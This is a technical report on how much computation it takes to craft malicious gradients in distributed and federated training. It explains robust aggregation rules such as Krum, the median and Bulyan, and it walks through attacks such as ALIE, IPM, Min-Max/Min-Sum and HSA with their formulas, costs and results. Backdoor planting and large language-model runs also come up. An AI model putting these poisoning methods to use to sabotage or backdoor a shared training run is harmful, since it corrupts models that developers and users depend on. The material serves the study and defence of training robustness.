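# The computational cost of crafting malicious gradients in distributed and federated training

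## How workers train a model together and what an honest update costs

Distributed training uses many computers at once to train a single machine-learning model. Each computer, or worker, processes some of the training data and computes a proposed change to the model, called an update. A server collects the updates, combines them into one step and sends the new model back. In federated learning, a variant of distributed training, the workers belong to many different owners, such as phone users, hospitals and firms, and the training data stays with them.

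Each worker sends the server a long list of numbers, and the server has no easy way to tell whether honest computation produced it. A dishonest worker can therefore send a false update, often called a malicious gradient. Most researchers who study the problem ask how much harm false updates can do, and assume the attacker has unlimited computing power. A separate question is how much computation it takes to produce a harmful update that passes for an honest one. The natural baseline is the computation an honest worker does in the same round.

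### Gradient descent, alone and shared

A model's parameters form a vector x, with billions of entries in a large language model. A loss function Q(x) measures how badly the model fits the training data at those parameters. The gradient of Q is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. An exact gradient would take a pass over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate g from a small random batch of examples, and repeats the step

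x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · g(t)

where t counts the rounds and γ sets the size of the step. The estimate is right on average but noisy. A batch four times as large halves the noise.

Data-parallel training spreads this work over n workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement. At the start of a round, the server broadcasts x(t). Each worker i draws its own examples and sends back a gradient estimate Vᵢ. The server then combines all n vectors with an aggregation rule F, which in ordinary training is the average, and uses F(V₁, …, Vₙ) in place of g(t).

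One exchange per step suits a data centre with fast cables but not phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, and the burden of computation on the device to be negligible by comparison. Their method, federated averaging, has workers compute more between exchanges so that fewer exchanges are needed. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the workers. A worker with nₖ examples makes E passes over them in batches of size B, which comes to E·nₖ/B steps of SGD, and then sends back its new parameters. The server averages these, weighting each worker by its share of the data. Workers could equally send the change in parameters, since the server knows the starting point. McMahan and colleagues found that the method needed 10 to 100 times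 fewer rounds than synchronised SGD.

Some language models are now trained with workers that take several local steps before sending an update. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes one such method, DiLoCo, in which each worker is a cluster of chips that trains alone for H steps. The server then averages the workers' parameter changes and treats the result as a gradient. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a method related to DiLoCo, with H = 30, to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links with no list of approved participants. In this report, "update" means either a single gradient or the parameter change after several local steps.

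Honest updates always differ somewhat because workers draw different examples. In federated learning, those examples also come from different populations, since one person's phone does not represent everybody's. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that taking more local steps (a larger H) lets the copies of the model drift further apart before they are combined again. A server that rejected every update that differed from the rest would therefore reject honest work too. It could check each update by having other machines repeat the computation, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, that defeats the purpose of distributing the work.

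### Why a plain average fails, and what replaces it

Computer scientists use the word Byzantine for a component that may behave in any way whatever. A Byzantine worker may send any vector at all, and the cause may be malice, a software bug or a stalled process. Blanchard and colleagues showed in two lines that an average cannot survive even one. Let U be any vector the attacker likes, and let worker n be the attacker:

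F = (V₁ + … + Vₙ) / n

Vₙ = n·U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁), and therefore F = U

The same trick works for any weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight, so one worker in a thousand can dictate every training step. An attacker who cannot see the other updates cannot produce U exactly, but can still outweigh them by sending a large enough vector.

A robust aggregation rule limits the harm Byzantine workers can do. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses the now-common definition. Suppose at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. The rule is robust if there is a fixed κ such that, for any set of n − f honest workers, the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of their updates is at most κ times the average squared distance of those updates from that mean. This limits the error in proportion to the natural spread of honest updates but does not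 eliminate it, so Byzantine workers can still do some harm.

The simplest robust rules treat each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the workers' values for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. If five workers send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 for a parameter, the mean is 202, but the median is 3, as is the mean after trimming one value from each end.

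Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one worker's whole vector. An obvious way to do that is to take the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it: one sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole group away, and the other sends that displaced centre and wins. Krum therefore ignores distant vectors. It gives each worker the score

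s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 vectors Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

and outputs the vector with the lowest score. The proof of its resilience requires n > 2f + 2. Later work often counts neighbours slightly differently; *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), for instance, discards the f furthest vectors where the original discards f + 1. MultiKrum averages the m lowest-scoring vectors instead of keeping one. Practitioners have long preferred it, although the first proof that it is robust came only with Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

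Bulyan, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), combines the two approaches. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors, then, for each parameter, averages the selected values nearest their median. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine.

### The price of one honest update

For a dense transformer, the standard design of language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), a short formula gives the cost. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication by matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, needs two products of the same size: one carries the error signal back to the layer before,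 and the other yields the gradient for the matrix itself. That makes two operations forward and four backward. A gradient for a model with N parameters over T tokens therefore takes about

6 · N · T floating-point operations.

The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper excludes the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into vectors, from the parameter count N. It also omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of this omitted part to the rest of the computation as the text length divided by eight times the model's width.

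In the Covenant-72B run, each worker processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per local step, or 393,216 tokens. One step took about 6 × 72 billion × 393,216 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 30 steps behind one update took about 5.1 × 10¹⁸. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 85 minutes for those 30 steps. With a width of 8,192, the attention term that the formula omits would add only about 3%. The optimiser's arithmetic is negligible, at a handful of operations per parameter per step compared with 2.4 million for the gradient. Workers that save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them perform somewhat more operations than the formula implies.

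The total computation an honest worker spends on one update is the honest gradient cost, C. It covers one gradient in data-parallel training and all of the worker's gradients when it takes local steps. C varies enormously between training runs. McMahan and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network of 199,210 parameters on 600 images for 240 steps of 50 images each. Because the network consists of plain matrix layers, the same six operations per parameter apply, here for each image, and the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. This is about 350 million times less than one Covenant update. Any attack on the small network would look trivial in raw operations, whatever its method, so it is more informative to measure an attack's computation in multiples of C.

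To attack a plain average, the attacker adds up the other workers' vectors and subtracts the total from n·U, which takes roughly n operations per parameter. With 20 workers and 72 billion parameters, that is about 1.4 × 10¹² operations, less than a millionth of C. This estimate applies to a plain average at the scale of the Covenant run, not to the run itself, which screened and rescaled what its workers sent. The attacker computes no gradient but needs a copy of every other worker's update.

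### What else an attacker needs, and to what end

An attacker thus needs more than computation. It also needs suitable data to estimate what honest workers will send, or to train the model towards some chosen behaviour. Information about the other workers' updates takes effort to get as well, and how much depends on the system. In federated averaging on phones, each phone sends its update only to the server. In the Covenant run, Lidin and colleagues had workers upload their updates to online storage locations visible to all participants, so an attacker who uploaded late might have been able to read some of the others first.

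A worker also needs a place in the training round. A phone takes part only if the server selects it, and typically only while it is charging and on an unmetered connection. A Covenant worker was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. An attack that needs almost no computation can still be expensive because of these entry requirements. Papers on aggregation rules leave out this expense because they assume the attacker already controls f workers.

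That literature also tends to assume that attackers have the information they need. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the vectors of all the other workers, and can act together. In Yin and colleagues' model, they may know the whole system and collude. Neither definition limits the attackers' computation. This is the right choice for a proof of robustness, because a guarantee against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones, but it makes these papers poor evidence of how much computation an attack requires.

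A full-knowledge attacker sees the honest workers' updates for the current round before sending a false one. A limited-knowledge attacker sees only the shared model, its past versions and the data of the workers it controls. The past versions are useful because, by the SGD equation, the difference between two successive models is the last aggregated step, up to the factor γ. The limited-knowledge attacker can also compute honest gradients on the data it sees, but each one takes about C in computation.

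Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to degrade the model's overall performance or keep training from ever settling. Others want to plant a backdoor, which is a specific behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally, such as a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the input. The aim affects how much computation the attack needs. Almost any direction that leads away from the honest one will degrade the model, and an attacker may be able to find one by doing arithmetic on other workers' vectors. A backdoor has to teach the model something specific, so the attacker usually finds the right update by training on examples of the behaviour, which requires computing gradients.

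*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) surveys these threats and two related ones. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many workers, which gives it more influence over the aggregate but requires more accounts or devices. A free rider sends made-up updates to get the benefits of taking part, such as the finished model or a payment, without doing the work. Free riders need not intend any harm, but like saboteurs they must produce an update that the server accepts, and free riding is worthwhile only if this takes less computation than C.

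## What makes an update both harmful and plausible

An attacker who controls f of the n workers has to find a vector that does damage and still gets past the server. Suppose the h = n − f honest workers send V₁, …, Vₕ and each of the attacker's workers sends the same vector v. The attacker's problem in one round is to

maximise H(F(V₁, …, Vₕ, v, …, v)) over all v in P

where F is the aggregation rule, H measures the harm its output does, and P is the set of plausible updates: those that the server's check or aggregation rule treats as it would an honest one. The f vectors need not be identical, but copies simplify the problem, and against some rules they support one another.

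For example, suppose a model has a million parameters, and each coordinate of an honest update varies independently around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The true gradient g is then 0.1 in every coordinate. The attacker sends −0.2 in every coordinate, which is directly opposite to g.

### Measures of harm

If the server takes a small step of size γ using F, the loss changes by about −γ⟨g, F⟩, where ⟨g, F⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. The loss therefore rises when the inner product is negative. In the example, an honest update has an inner product of about 10,000 with the gradient, and the false one has −20,000, so following the false update alone would raise the loss about twice as fast as following an honest one would lower it.

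Another common measure is displacement, the distance between the aggregate with the false updates and the aggregate without them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a study of attacks on federated learning under realistic conditions, uses it as the attacker's objective. Displacement is easy to compute, but it ignores direction, which can matter a great deal. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) compared two versions of an attack on a simple classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of test images. One version maximised total displacement, and the other maximised displacement against the direction in which each parameter was about to move. Under the trimmed mean, the first left the classifier with an error rate of 10% and the second with 52%. Under the median, the rates were 12% and 29%. Krum was the only rule against which direction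 made little difference, with rates of 87% and 80%.

Lost accuracy is closer than displacement to what a saboteur wants, but it depends on every round of training, so it can't be measured from a single update. The two can also differ sharply. A single malicious worker can move a plain average by any amount, yet in the simulations of *Back to the Drawing Board*, attackers who controlled 0.01% of the devices lowered one image classifier's accuracy by only about 2 points from 82.3%, because the server selected so few devices per round that most rounds included no attacker. The paper compares the best accuracy reached in any round, so a model that peaked and then collapsed would count as barely harmed.

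### Tests of plausibility

A server can test an update's distance from the mean of the others, its length (norm), the range of its individual coordinates, or the cosine of its angle with a reference direction. An update can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table adds a second false update to the example, the honest mean with one coordinate lowered by 1,500.

| | Honest update | −0.2 in every coordinate | Mean with one coordinate lowered by 1,500 |
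|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from honest mean | 1,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Length | 1,005 | 200 | 1,503 |
| Largest deviation in one coordinate | about 5 | 0.3 | 1,500 |
| Cosine with true gradient | 0.10 | −1 | 0.07 |
| Inner product with true gradient | 10,000 | −20,000 | 9,850 |

The −0.2 vector looks better than an honest update on the first three rows, because it is closer to the mean, shorter, and unremarkable in every coordinate, where about 38% of honest workers send a lower value. Its cosine with the true gradient would expose it, but the server does not have the true gradient. The server could instead compare the updates with one another. Two honest updates have a cosine of about 0.01, while the false one has a cosine of about −0.10 with each honest update, so the comparison would expose the attack in this idealised setting. It is less reliable when workers hold different kinds of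 data, because honest updates may then oppose one another too.

The single-coordinate spike has the opposite profile. Any check on coordinate ranges catches it, but its cosine and inner product are nearly those of an honest update. It is harmless as measured by inner product, but five times worse than the −0.2 vector as measured by displacement.

The leeway z is the false update's distance from the honest mean divided by an honest update's typical distance from that mean. For the −0.2 vector, z = 300/1,000 = 0.3. An attacker's leeway depends on the test and on the rule.

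Whether the server accepts an update may also depend on chance. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) models the adversary's choice of error as a game in which a larger error does more damage but is less likely to be accepted. In one two-dimensional example, the adversary's best strategy was to add noise of fixed length in a random direction, and the server accepted the result only about 45% of the time. Keeping an update plausible can also remove nearly all of its effect. *FedReview* (2024) found that a popular attack that keeps false updates within the spread of honest ones was ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server applied no defence, because the updates were too small to cancel the honest workers' progress.

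### Why high dimension creates room

An honest update's squared distance from the mean is the sum of a million squared deviations, averaging about 1. This sum hardly varies, so practically every honest update lies at a distance between 997 and 1,003 from the mean. A false update at a distance of 300 is much closer to the mean than any honest update, but a rule that penalises only large distances will not flag it.

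By contrast, honest updates vary very little along any single direction. Their component along the gradient is 100, with a standard deviation of 1. The false update's component is −200, 300 standard deviations away, so a server that knew which direction to examine would spot it immediately. But a test of total distance combines the deviations in all million directions, so the attacker can concentrate in one direction the deviation that an honest update spreads over all of them. An honest update's typical total deviation is √d times its standard deviation in one direction, where d is the number of parameters. Here that factor is 1,000.

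If the example had one parameter instead of a million, an honest update would have the wrong sign 46% of the time. With a million parameters, an honest update reliably points downhill, and ordinary training works well. But relative to the length of the gradient, the distances between updates are just as large as with one parameter, so rules based on distance gain nothing from the added reliability.

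To oppose the gradient, an update must be further from it than the gradient's own length, which is 100 in the example. Honest updates are 1,000 away, so a leeway of more than 0.1 times that distance is enough to reverse the direction of training. If honest updates were 50 away, the attacker would need a leeway of more than twice that distance.

### Krum chooses the false update

Suppose there are 20 workers, 6 of them false, so that each Krum score sums the squared distances to the 12 nearest neighbours. In millions, the squared distances are

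- between two honest updates: 1 + 1 = 2
- between a false and an honest update: 1 + 0.3² = 1.09
- between two false updates: 0

A false update's neighbours are 5 copies of itself and 7 honest updates, so its score is 7 × 1.09 = 7.63. An honest update is closer to the false updates than to other honest ones, so its neighbours are all 6 false updates and 6 honest ones, and its score is 6 × 1.09 + 6 × 2 = 18.54. Krum outputs the update with the lowest score, which is the false one. Random variation in the distances is well below 1%, too small to change the result.

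Krum would choose the false update even without the copies. If only one of the 20 updates were false, it would score 12 × 1.09 = 13.08, against 1.09 + 11 × 2 = 23.09 for an honest one, because an update close to the centre of the cloud is nearer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other. With six copies, the attacker could move the false vector much further out, and Krum would keep choosing it up to a leeway of about 1.56, or −1.46 in every coordinate.

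None of this contradicts the proof of Krum's resilience. Blanchard and colleagues require the honest updates to agree well enough that

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where σ is the standard deviation per coordinate and η(n, f) is a factor that grows with the number of workers. For 20 workers and 6 attackers, η is about 14.4. The left side is then about 14,400 and the right side 100. To close that gap, the honest workers would need batches about 21,000 times larger, and C would rise by the same factor.

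The condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary, as *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out, so a rule may still be resilient when the condition is not met. Some requirement of this kind is needed because, according to *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), the Byzantine minority controls the aggregate if the honest majority does not agree.

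Other rules also fail in the example. The coordinate-wise median equals −0.2 in about two thirds of the coordinates and averages about −0.15 over all of them. MultiKrum, which averages the 14 best-scoring vectors, gives about −0.03 per coordinate. The plain average gives +0.01, so it still moves downhill, but slowly.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, saw the same ordering in real training. They measured leeway in standard deviations per coordinate, which matches z when every coordinate is shifted by the same number of standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they shifted the updates from 20% of the workers by one standard deviation. The model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift among all the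 workers, though it would have failed against a cruder attack.

Baruch and colleagues also measured how much harm shifts of different sizes do by shifting every worker's parameters with no defence in place. Shifts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, 20.9% and 17.5%, respectively. Accuracy on MNIST, an easier task, fell from 96.1% to 89.0%, 82.4% and 77.8%.

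They estimated the leeway, z, from the number of honest workers who must lie further out than the attackers for the false value to become the median. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, only 2 honest workers are needed, and their formula gives z = 1.75. In the 20-worker example, 5 are needed and z is 0.67. The formula somewhat overestimates the leeway because it counts the attackers among the workers who might lie further out. Counting only the 14 honest workers gives 0.37, which still leaves room for the −0.2 vector.

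### The √d margin and Bulyan

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, is the best-known analysis of this problem and focuses on the spike, a large change to a single coordinate of the update. It argued that a proof of convergence is not enough for neural networks, because their loss has many flat or low points, some of which give much worse models than others. An attacker can therefore let training converge while steering it to a useless model.

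Their attack takes the mean of the honest updates and adds as much as possible to one coordinate. Distance-based rules allow a margin that grows like √d, because a rule that tolerates a small disagreement in every coordinate also tolerates the same total disagreement in one. In the running example, Krum would accept a spike of about 1,560 in a coordinate where honest values vary by 1, which is the earlier leeway of 1.56 concentrated in one coordinate.

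El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on small networks, with attackers making up nearly half the workers. On MNIST, 27 attackers joined 30 honest workers and attacked for only the first 50 rounds. Training under Krum, and under a related rule that picks the vector with the smallest total distance to the others, had not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 18 attackers, 21 honest workers and no pause in the attack, Krum's accuracy was down by 33% after 1,000 rounds and the related rule produced no useful model. A third rule, which averages the most tightly clustered subset of updates, withstood the attack on both tasks, but it must examine so many subsets that it is practical only for a few workers. The learning rate also mattered. With fewer attackers and a rate of 0.2 instead of 1, Krum withstood the attack on MNIST, but training was too slow to be useful.

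They proposed Bulyan, whose second stage works coordinate by coordinate and discards a large deviation in a single coordinate. They proved that each coordinate of its output differs from any honest worker's value by at most the order of s/√d on average, where s is the typical distance of a whole honest update from the mean. With 30 honest workers and 9 attackers, the attack did not affect Bulyan on either task, and on MNIST Bulyan was as accurate as averaging only the honest updates.

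The bound is looser than it sounds because s usually grows with the number of parameters. In the example, s is 1,000 and d is a million, so s/√d is 1. Bulyan prevents a large error concentrated in one coordinate, but it may still be off by about 1 in every coordinate at once. Outputting the −0.2 vector requires an error of only 0.3 per coordinate. If the example had the 27 workers Bulyan requires to tolerate six attackers, the first stage would select all six false updates among its 15, and the second stage would then output exactly −0.2 in about nine coordinates out of ten. Experiments also show that Bulyan is vulnerable. Besides the CIFAR-10 result of Baruch and colleagues, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* reports an attack that raised Bulyan's error rate on MNIST from 14% to 38% with 20 attackers among 100 workers.

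### The error that robust training cannot avoid

There is a limit to how much a better aggregation rule can reduce an attacker's leeway. The robustness constant κ caps a rule's squared error as a multiple of the honest updates' mean squared spread. With f attackers among n participants, κ cannot be below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 for 6 attackers among 20. The proven constants for actual rules are larger. In the same case, the formulas collected in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) give 7.9 for the trimmed mean, 10.5 for Krum and 12.25 for the median.

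When Krum outputs the −0.2 vector, its squared error is about 0.17 times the honest spread. The output therefore easily satisfies the definition of robustness, even with the smallest constant any rule could achieve, yet every step increases the loss.

Ruan and colleagues worked out what this tolerance costs over a whole training run. They let the gradients on different workers' data differ from the overall gradient ∇f by an average squared distance of at most G² + B²‖∇f‖², where G and B describe how unlike the workers' data are. They then constructed a problem, and a rule satisfying the definition, for which the squared length of the gradient never falls below the order of

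κG² / (1 − κB²)

however long training continues. The floor matches the upper bound they proved for robust training in general, so the bound is tight. If workers send plain stochastic gradients, sampling noise adds a second unavoidable term of the same form, with the variance of the whole gradient estimate in place of G².

In the example, all the spread is sampling noise, and the variance is a million. Even with κ = 0.75, the guarantee no longer applies once the gradient's length falls to the order of 870. The actual gradient has length 100, so the theory does not guarantee any progress.

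Momentum reduces this noise. Each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, which takes almost no extra computation. If the average gives a weight of 0.99 to the past and the gradient changes slowly, the spread of honest updates in each coordinate falls from 1 to about 0.07. Honest updates then lie about 71 from the mean, while the −0.2 vector lies 300 away and is a clear outlier, so Krum picks an honest update.

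Momentum does not reduce the effect of differences in the workers' data, which persist from round to round. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which analyses a recent momentum-based optimiser, also finds that averaging over time reduces the noise, but tuning the step size or the momentum cannot remove the error caused by differing data.

The server cannot tell an attacker from an honest participant with unusual data, as a proof by Shi and colleagues shows. They construct two training problems with different best models and a robust rule that returns the same output on both. Any training method that uses only this output must be wrong on at least one of them.

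Both lower bounds concern the worst rule that meets the definition, so a particular rule may do better on a particular problem. But Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier bound that applies even to the best rule that ignores workers' identities. Under that bound, when B is zero, the unavoidable gradient length is on the order of √δ · G, where δ is the share of Byzantine workers.

All these bounds hold for an attacker with unlimited computation, and El Mhamdi and colleagues explicitly grant their attacker "arbitrary fast computation". Leeway determines how much harm is possible, but not how much computation it takes to find a vector that causes that harm. In the example, it took very little, because the honest mean was given and the attacker only had to multiply it by −2. In a real training run, the attacker first has to obtain or estimate that mean.

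## Attacks computed from the other workers' updates

A full-knowledge attacker has every honest update of the current round, so it can compute their mean directly. The attacks in this section add a perturbation to that mean. They need different amounts of computation mainly because some set the size of the perturbation by a formula and others search for it.

Attackers in deployed systems rarely see the honest updates in time, but researchers still test defences with attacks computed from them. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) uses two such attacks, although its threat model excludes attackers who see the honest updates in time. In *PoCQ* (2026), a study of federated learning without a central server, some of the simulated attackers receive all the honest updates of the round.

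### Attacks with a fixed formula

*A Little Is Enough*, the attack by Baruch and colleagues that later papers abbreviate to ALIE or LIE, shifts every parameter by the same number of standard deviations:

v = μ − z·σ

Here μ and σ are vectors that hold the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter. (The original adds the shift instead of subtracting it, which makes no difference to the leeway.) With h honest updates, the attacker does the following for each parameter:

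- add up the h values and divide by h, which takes h operations
- subtract the mean from each value, square the differences, average them and take the root, which takes 3h + 1
- multiply by z and subtract the result from the mean, which takes 2

The total is 4h + 3 operations per parameter, or 59 for the 14 honest workers in the running example. The operation count for the whole vector is proportional to d·n, the number of parameters times the number of workers. The attacker computes v once and sends it from all f of its workers. The multiple z depends only on n and f, so the attacker can look it up in a table of the normal distribution before training starts.

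ALIE usually damages training without reversing its direction. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura et al., 2024) measured its effect on a server that clips updates, which means shortening any update that lies too far from the previous round's aggregate. After clipping, the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to that aggregate (76 to 92 degrees) and pointed in almost the same direction from one round to the next (cosine 0.82 to 0.98). The model therefore drifted a little sideways each round, and these drifts added up. Clipping shortened the perturbation without changing its direction, and accuracy fell from 82% to 50% as z rose from 0.25 to 1.

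Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors within the same range of z, but that took training as well as the formula.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, proposed an even cheaper attack, inner product manipulation (IPM):

v = −ε·μ

This attack takes h operations per parameter to compute the mean and one for the multiplication, or 15 in the running example. The number of operations also grows as d·n. With ε = 2, the attack produces the −0.2 vector.

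The right ε depends on the aggregation rule. A plain average outputs (h − f·ε)·μ/n, so the attacker reverses it only if ε exceeds h/f, which is 2.3 in the example. Xie and colleagues found that a large ε defeats the median and a small one defeats Krum. The median depends only on the order of the values, so it does not penalise extreme ones, whereas Krum penalises distance between updates.

They also proved a condition under which the median must fail. Suppose honest workers outnumber attackers by one, and the true gradient is positive in some coordinate. If the attackers all send values below the smallest honest one, the median is that smallest honest value. Its expected value is negative whenever the true gradient in that coordinate is less than σ/√(h − 1). With 12 attackers among 25 workers, the threshold is 0.29 standard deviations. Gradients shrink as a model converges while the noise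 from random batches remains, so the gradient eventually falls below the threshold and the attack becomes easier without requiring more computation.

### Searching for the largest admissible perturbation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), recompute the size of the perturbation in every round. Their false update is

v = μ + γ·p

where p is a fixed direction and γ is as large as a constraint allows. They tried three directions: directly against the mean, against its sign in each coordinate, and along −σ as in ALIE. An attacker who does not know the aggregation rule can use either of two constraints:

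Min-Max: maxᵢ ‖v − Vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖

Min-Sum: Σᵢ ‖v − Vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

Min-Max requires the false update to be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum requires the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates to be no greater than the largest such sum for any honest update. In the running example, both constraints allow a leeway of about 1, so an attacker pushing directly against the gradient could send about −0.9 in every coordinate instead of −0.2.

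To find γ, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr start with a large value and test the constraint. They lower γ if the test fails and raise it if the test succeeds, halving the step each time. Twenty trials locate γ to about one part in a million of the starting value. A distance takes three operations per parameter (subtract, square, add), so the 91 pairs among 14 honest updates take 273. Building v and measuring its distance to all 14 updates takes 44 operations per parameter in each trial. The pairwise distances, the 20 trials and the preparation of μ and p together take about 1,200 operations per parameter, some 20 times as many as ALIE. The number of operations grows as d·n² for the pairwise distances and as d·n for each trial.

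For Min-Sum, the attacker can avoid both the pairwise distances and the search. Let S be the sum of the honest updates' squared distances from μ. Because the deviations from a mean add up to zero, the left side of the constraint equals h·γ²·‖p‖² + S, and the right side equals h·maxᵢ ‖Vᵢ − μ‖² + S. The constraint therefore reduces to

γ·‖p‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖Vᵢ − μ‖

The false update may be as far from the mean as the furthest honest update. Computing this takes about as many operations as ALIE, and the number of operations grows as d·n. Min-Max still needs the pairwise distances to set its limit. However, the attacker could avoid remeasuring distances in every trial, because each squared distance from v is a quadratic function of γ.

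An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can test each candidate γ on it, which requires running the rule once per trial. An older attack on Krum, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, halves γ until Krum first selects the false update, then stops. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr continued the search past that point. On MNIST with 20% of workers malicious, their attack reduced the model's accuracy by 33.9 points, compared with 20.5 for the older one. Against the trimmed mean, where the older attack uses a different heuristic, their attack reduced accuracy by 11.0 points and the older one by 1.2.

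Some of the improvement came from choosing p to suit the task. Under Krum, pushing directly against the mean raised accuracy on MNIST but reduced a classifier of shopping records to random guessing. An attacker who has to find a suitable p through trial training runs must compute all the gradients for those runs, which could take far more computation than the attack itself.

### What the extra computation buys

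Özfatura and colleagues designed their hybrid sparse attack (HSA) to do more damage than ALIE without a search. It shifts a chosen few parameters, about 0.5% in their main experiments, by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest by ALIE's small z. If all parameters varied equally and ALIE's z were 0.25, the larger shifts would raise the leeway the attack needs only from 0.25 to 0.27.

The attackers choose the parameters with an adapted version of a pruning algorithm, which normally identifies the connections a network most needs so that the rest can be removed. Each pruning step takes one gradient on the attackers' own data. The pruning is done only once, so even 100 such gradients, spread over the roughly 6,000 rounds of the paper's training runs, would add less than 2% of C per round. A dynamic version, DHSA, searches for the smaller shift in every round under a Min-Sum constraint.

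The timings for these attacks come from an A40, an Nvidia data-centre chip, running ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 700,000 parameters. They appear in a revised version of the paper, which cites work from 2025. They also cover two attacks that start from the attacker's own gradient, measured with and without the time to compute it. The difference implies that C was about 12 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images.

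The table gives the time to compute one false update and the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training with 5 attackers among 25 workers. Accuracy is the average over the eight aggregation rules for which the paper lists results, and random guessing would score 10%. ROP is an earlier attack by the same researchers that sets the perturbation at a chosen angle.

| Attack | Time, 25 workers | Time, 100 workers | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, differing data |
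|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 88% | 86% |
| IPM | 0.43 ms (0.04 C) | 2.06 ms (0.17 C) | 77% | 72% |
| ALIE | 0.47 ms (0.04 C) | 2.64 ms (0.22 C) | 64% | 47% |
| ROP | 1.91 ms (0.16 C) | 5.53 ms (0.46 C) | 61% | 48% |
| HSA | 0.47 ms (0.04 C) | 2.68 ms (0.22 C) | 39% | 12% |
| Min-Max | 31.75 ms (2.6 C) | 213.78 ms (18 C) | 55% | 49% |
| Min-Sum | 33.24 ms (2.8 C) | 205.15 ms (17 C) | 50% | 33% |
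| DHSA | 31.40 ms (2.6 C) | 190.28 ms (16 C) | 39% | 16% |

Even the slowest attack in the table takes less computation than the honest work it replaces. Apart from ROP, the attacks with a fixed formula took under 3 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time for an honest gradient. The searches took several times C, but one search serves all the attackers. With 25 workers, the five attackers skip five honest gradients, which would take about 60 milliseconds, and run a search that takes about 32. With 100 workers, of whom 20 are malicious, the attackers would skip 240 milliseconds of work, and the search would take at most 214.

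The searches added little damage for the extra time they took. Min-Sum took about 70 times as long as ALIE and lowered accuracy by a further 14 points on both kinds of data. HSA took as long per round as ALIE but did more damage than Min-Max or Min-Sum, and adding a search to it made no clear difference. In the paper's own averages for similar data, which seem to include a ninth rule, DHSA beats HSA by about 5 points. Each result rests on only three runs, and many vary by 10 points or more between runs, so small gaps mean little. The two attacks that start from the attacker's own gradient needed at least C in computation and did the least damage, leaving accuracy on similar data at about 85%.

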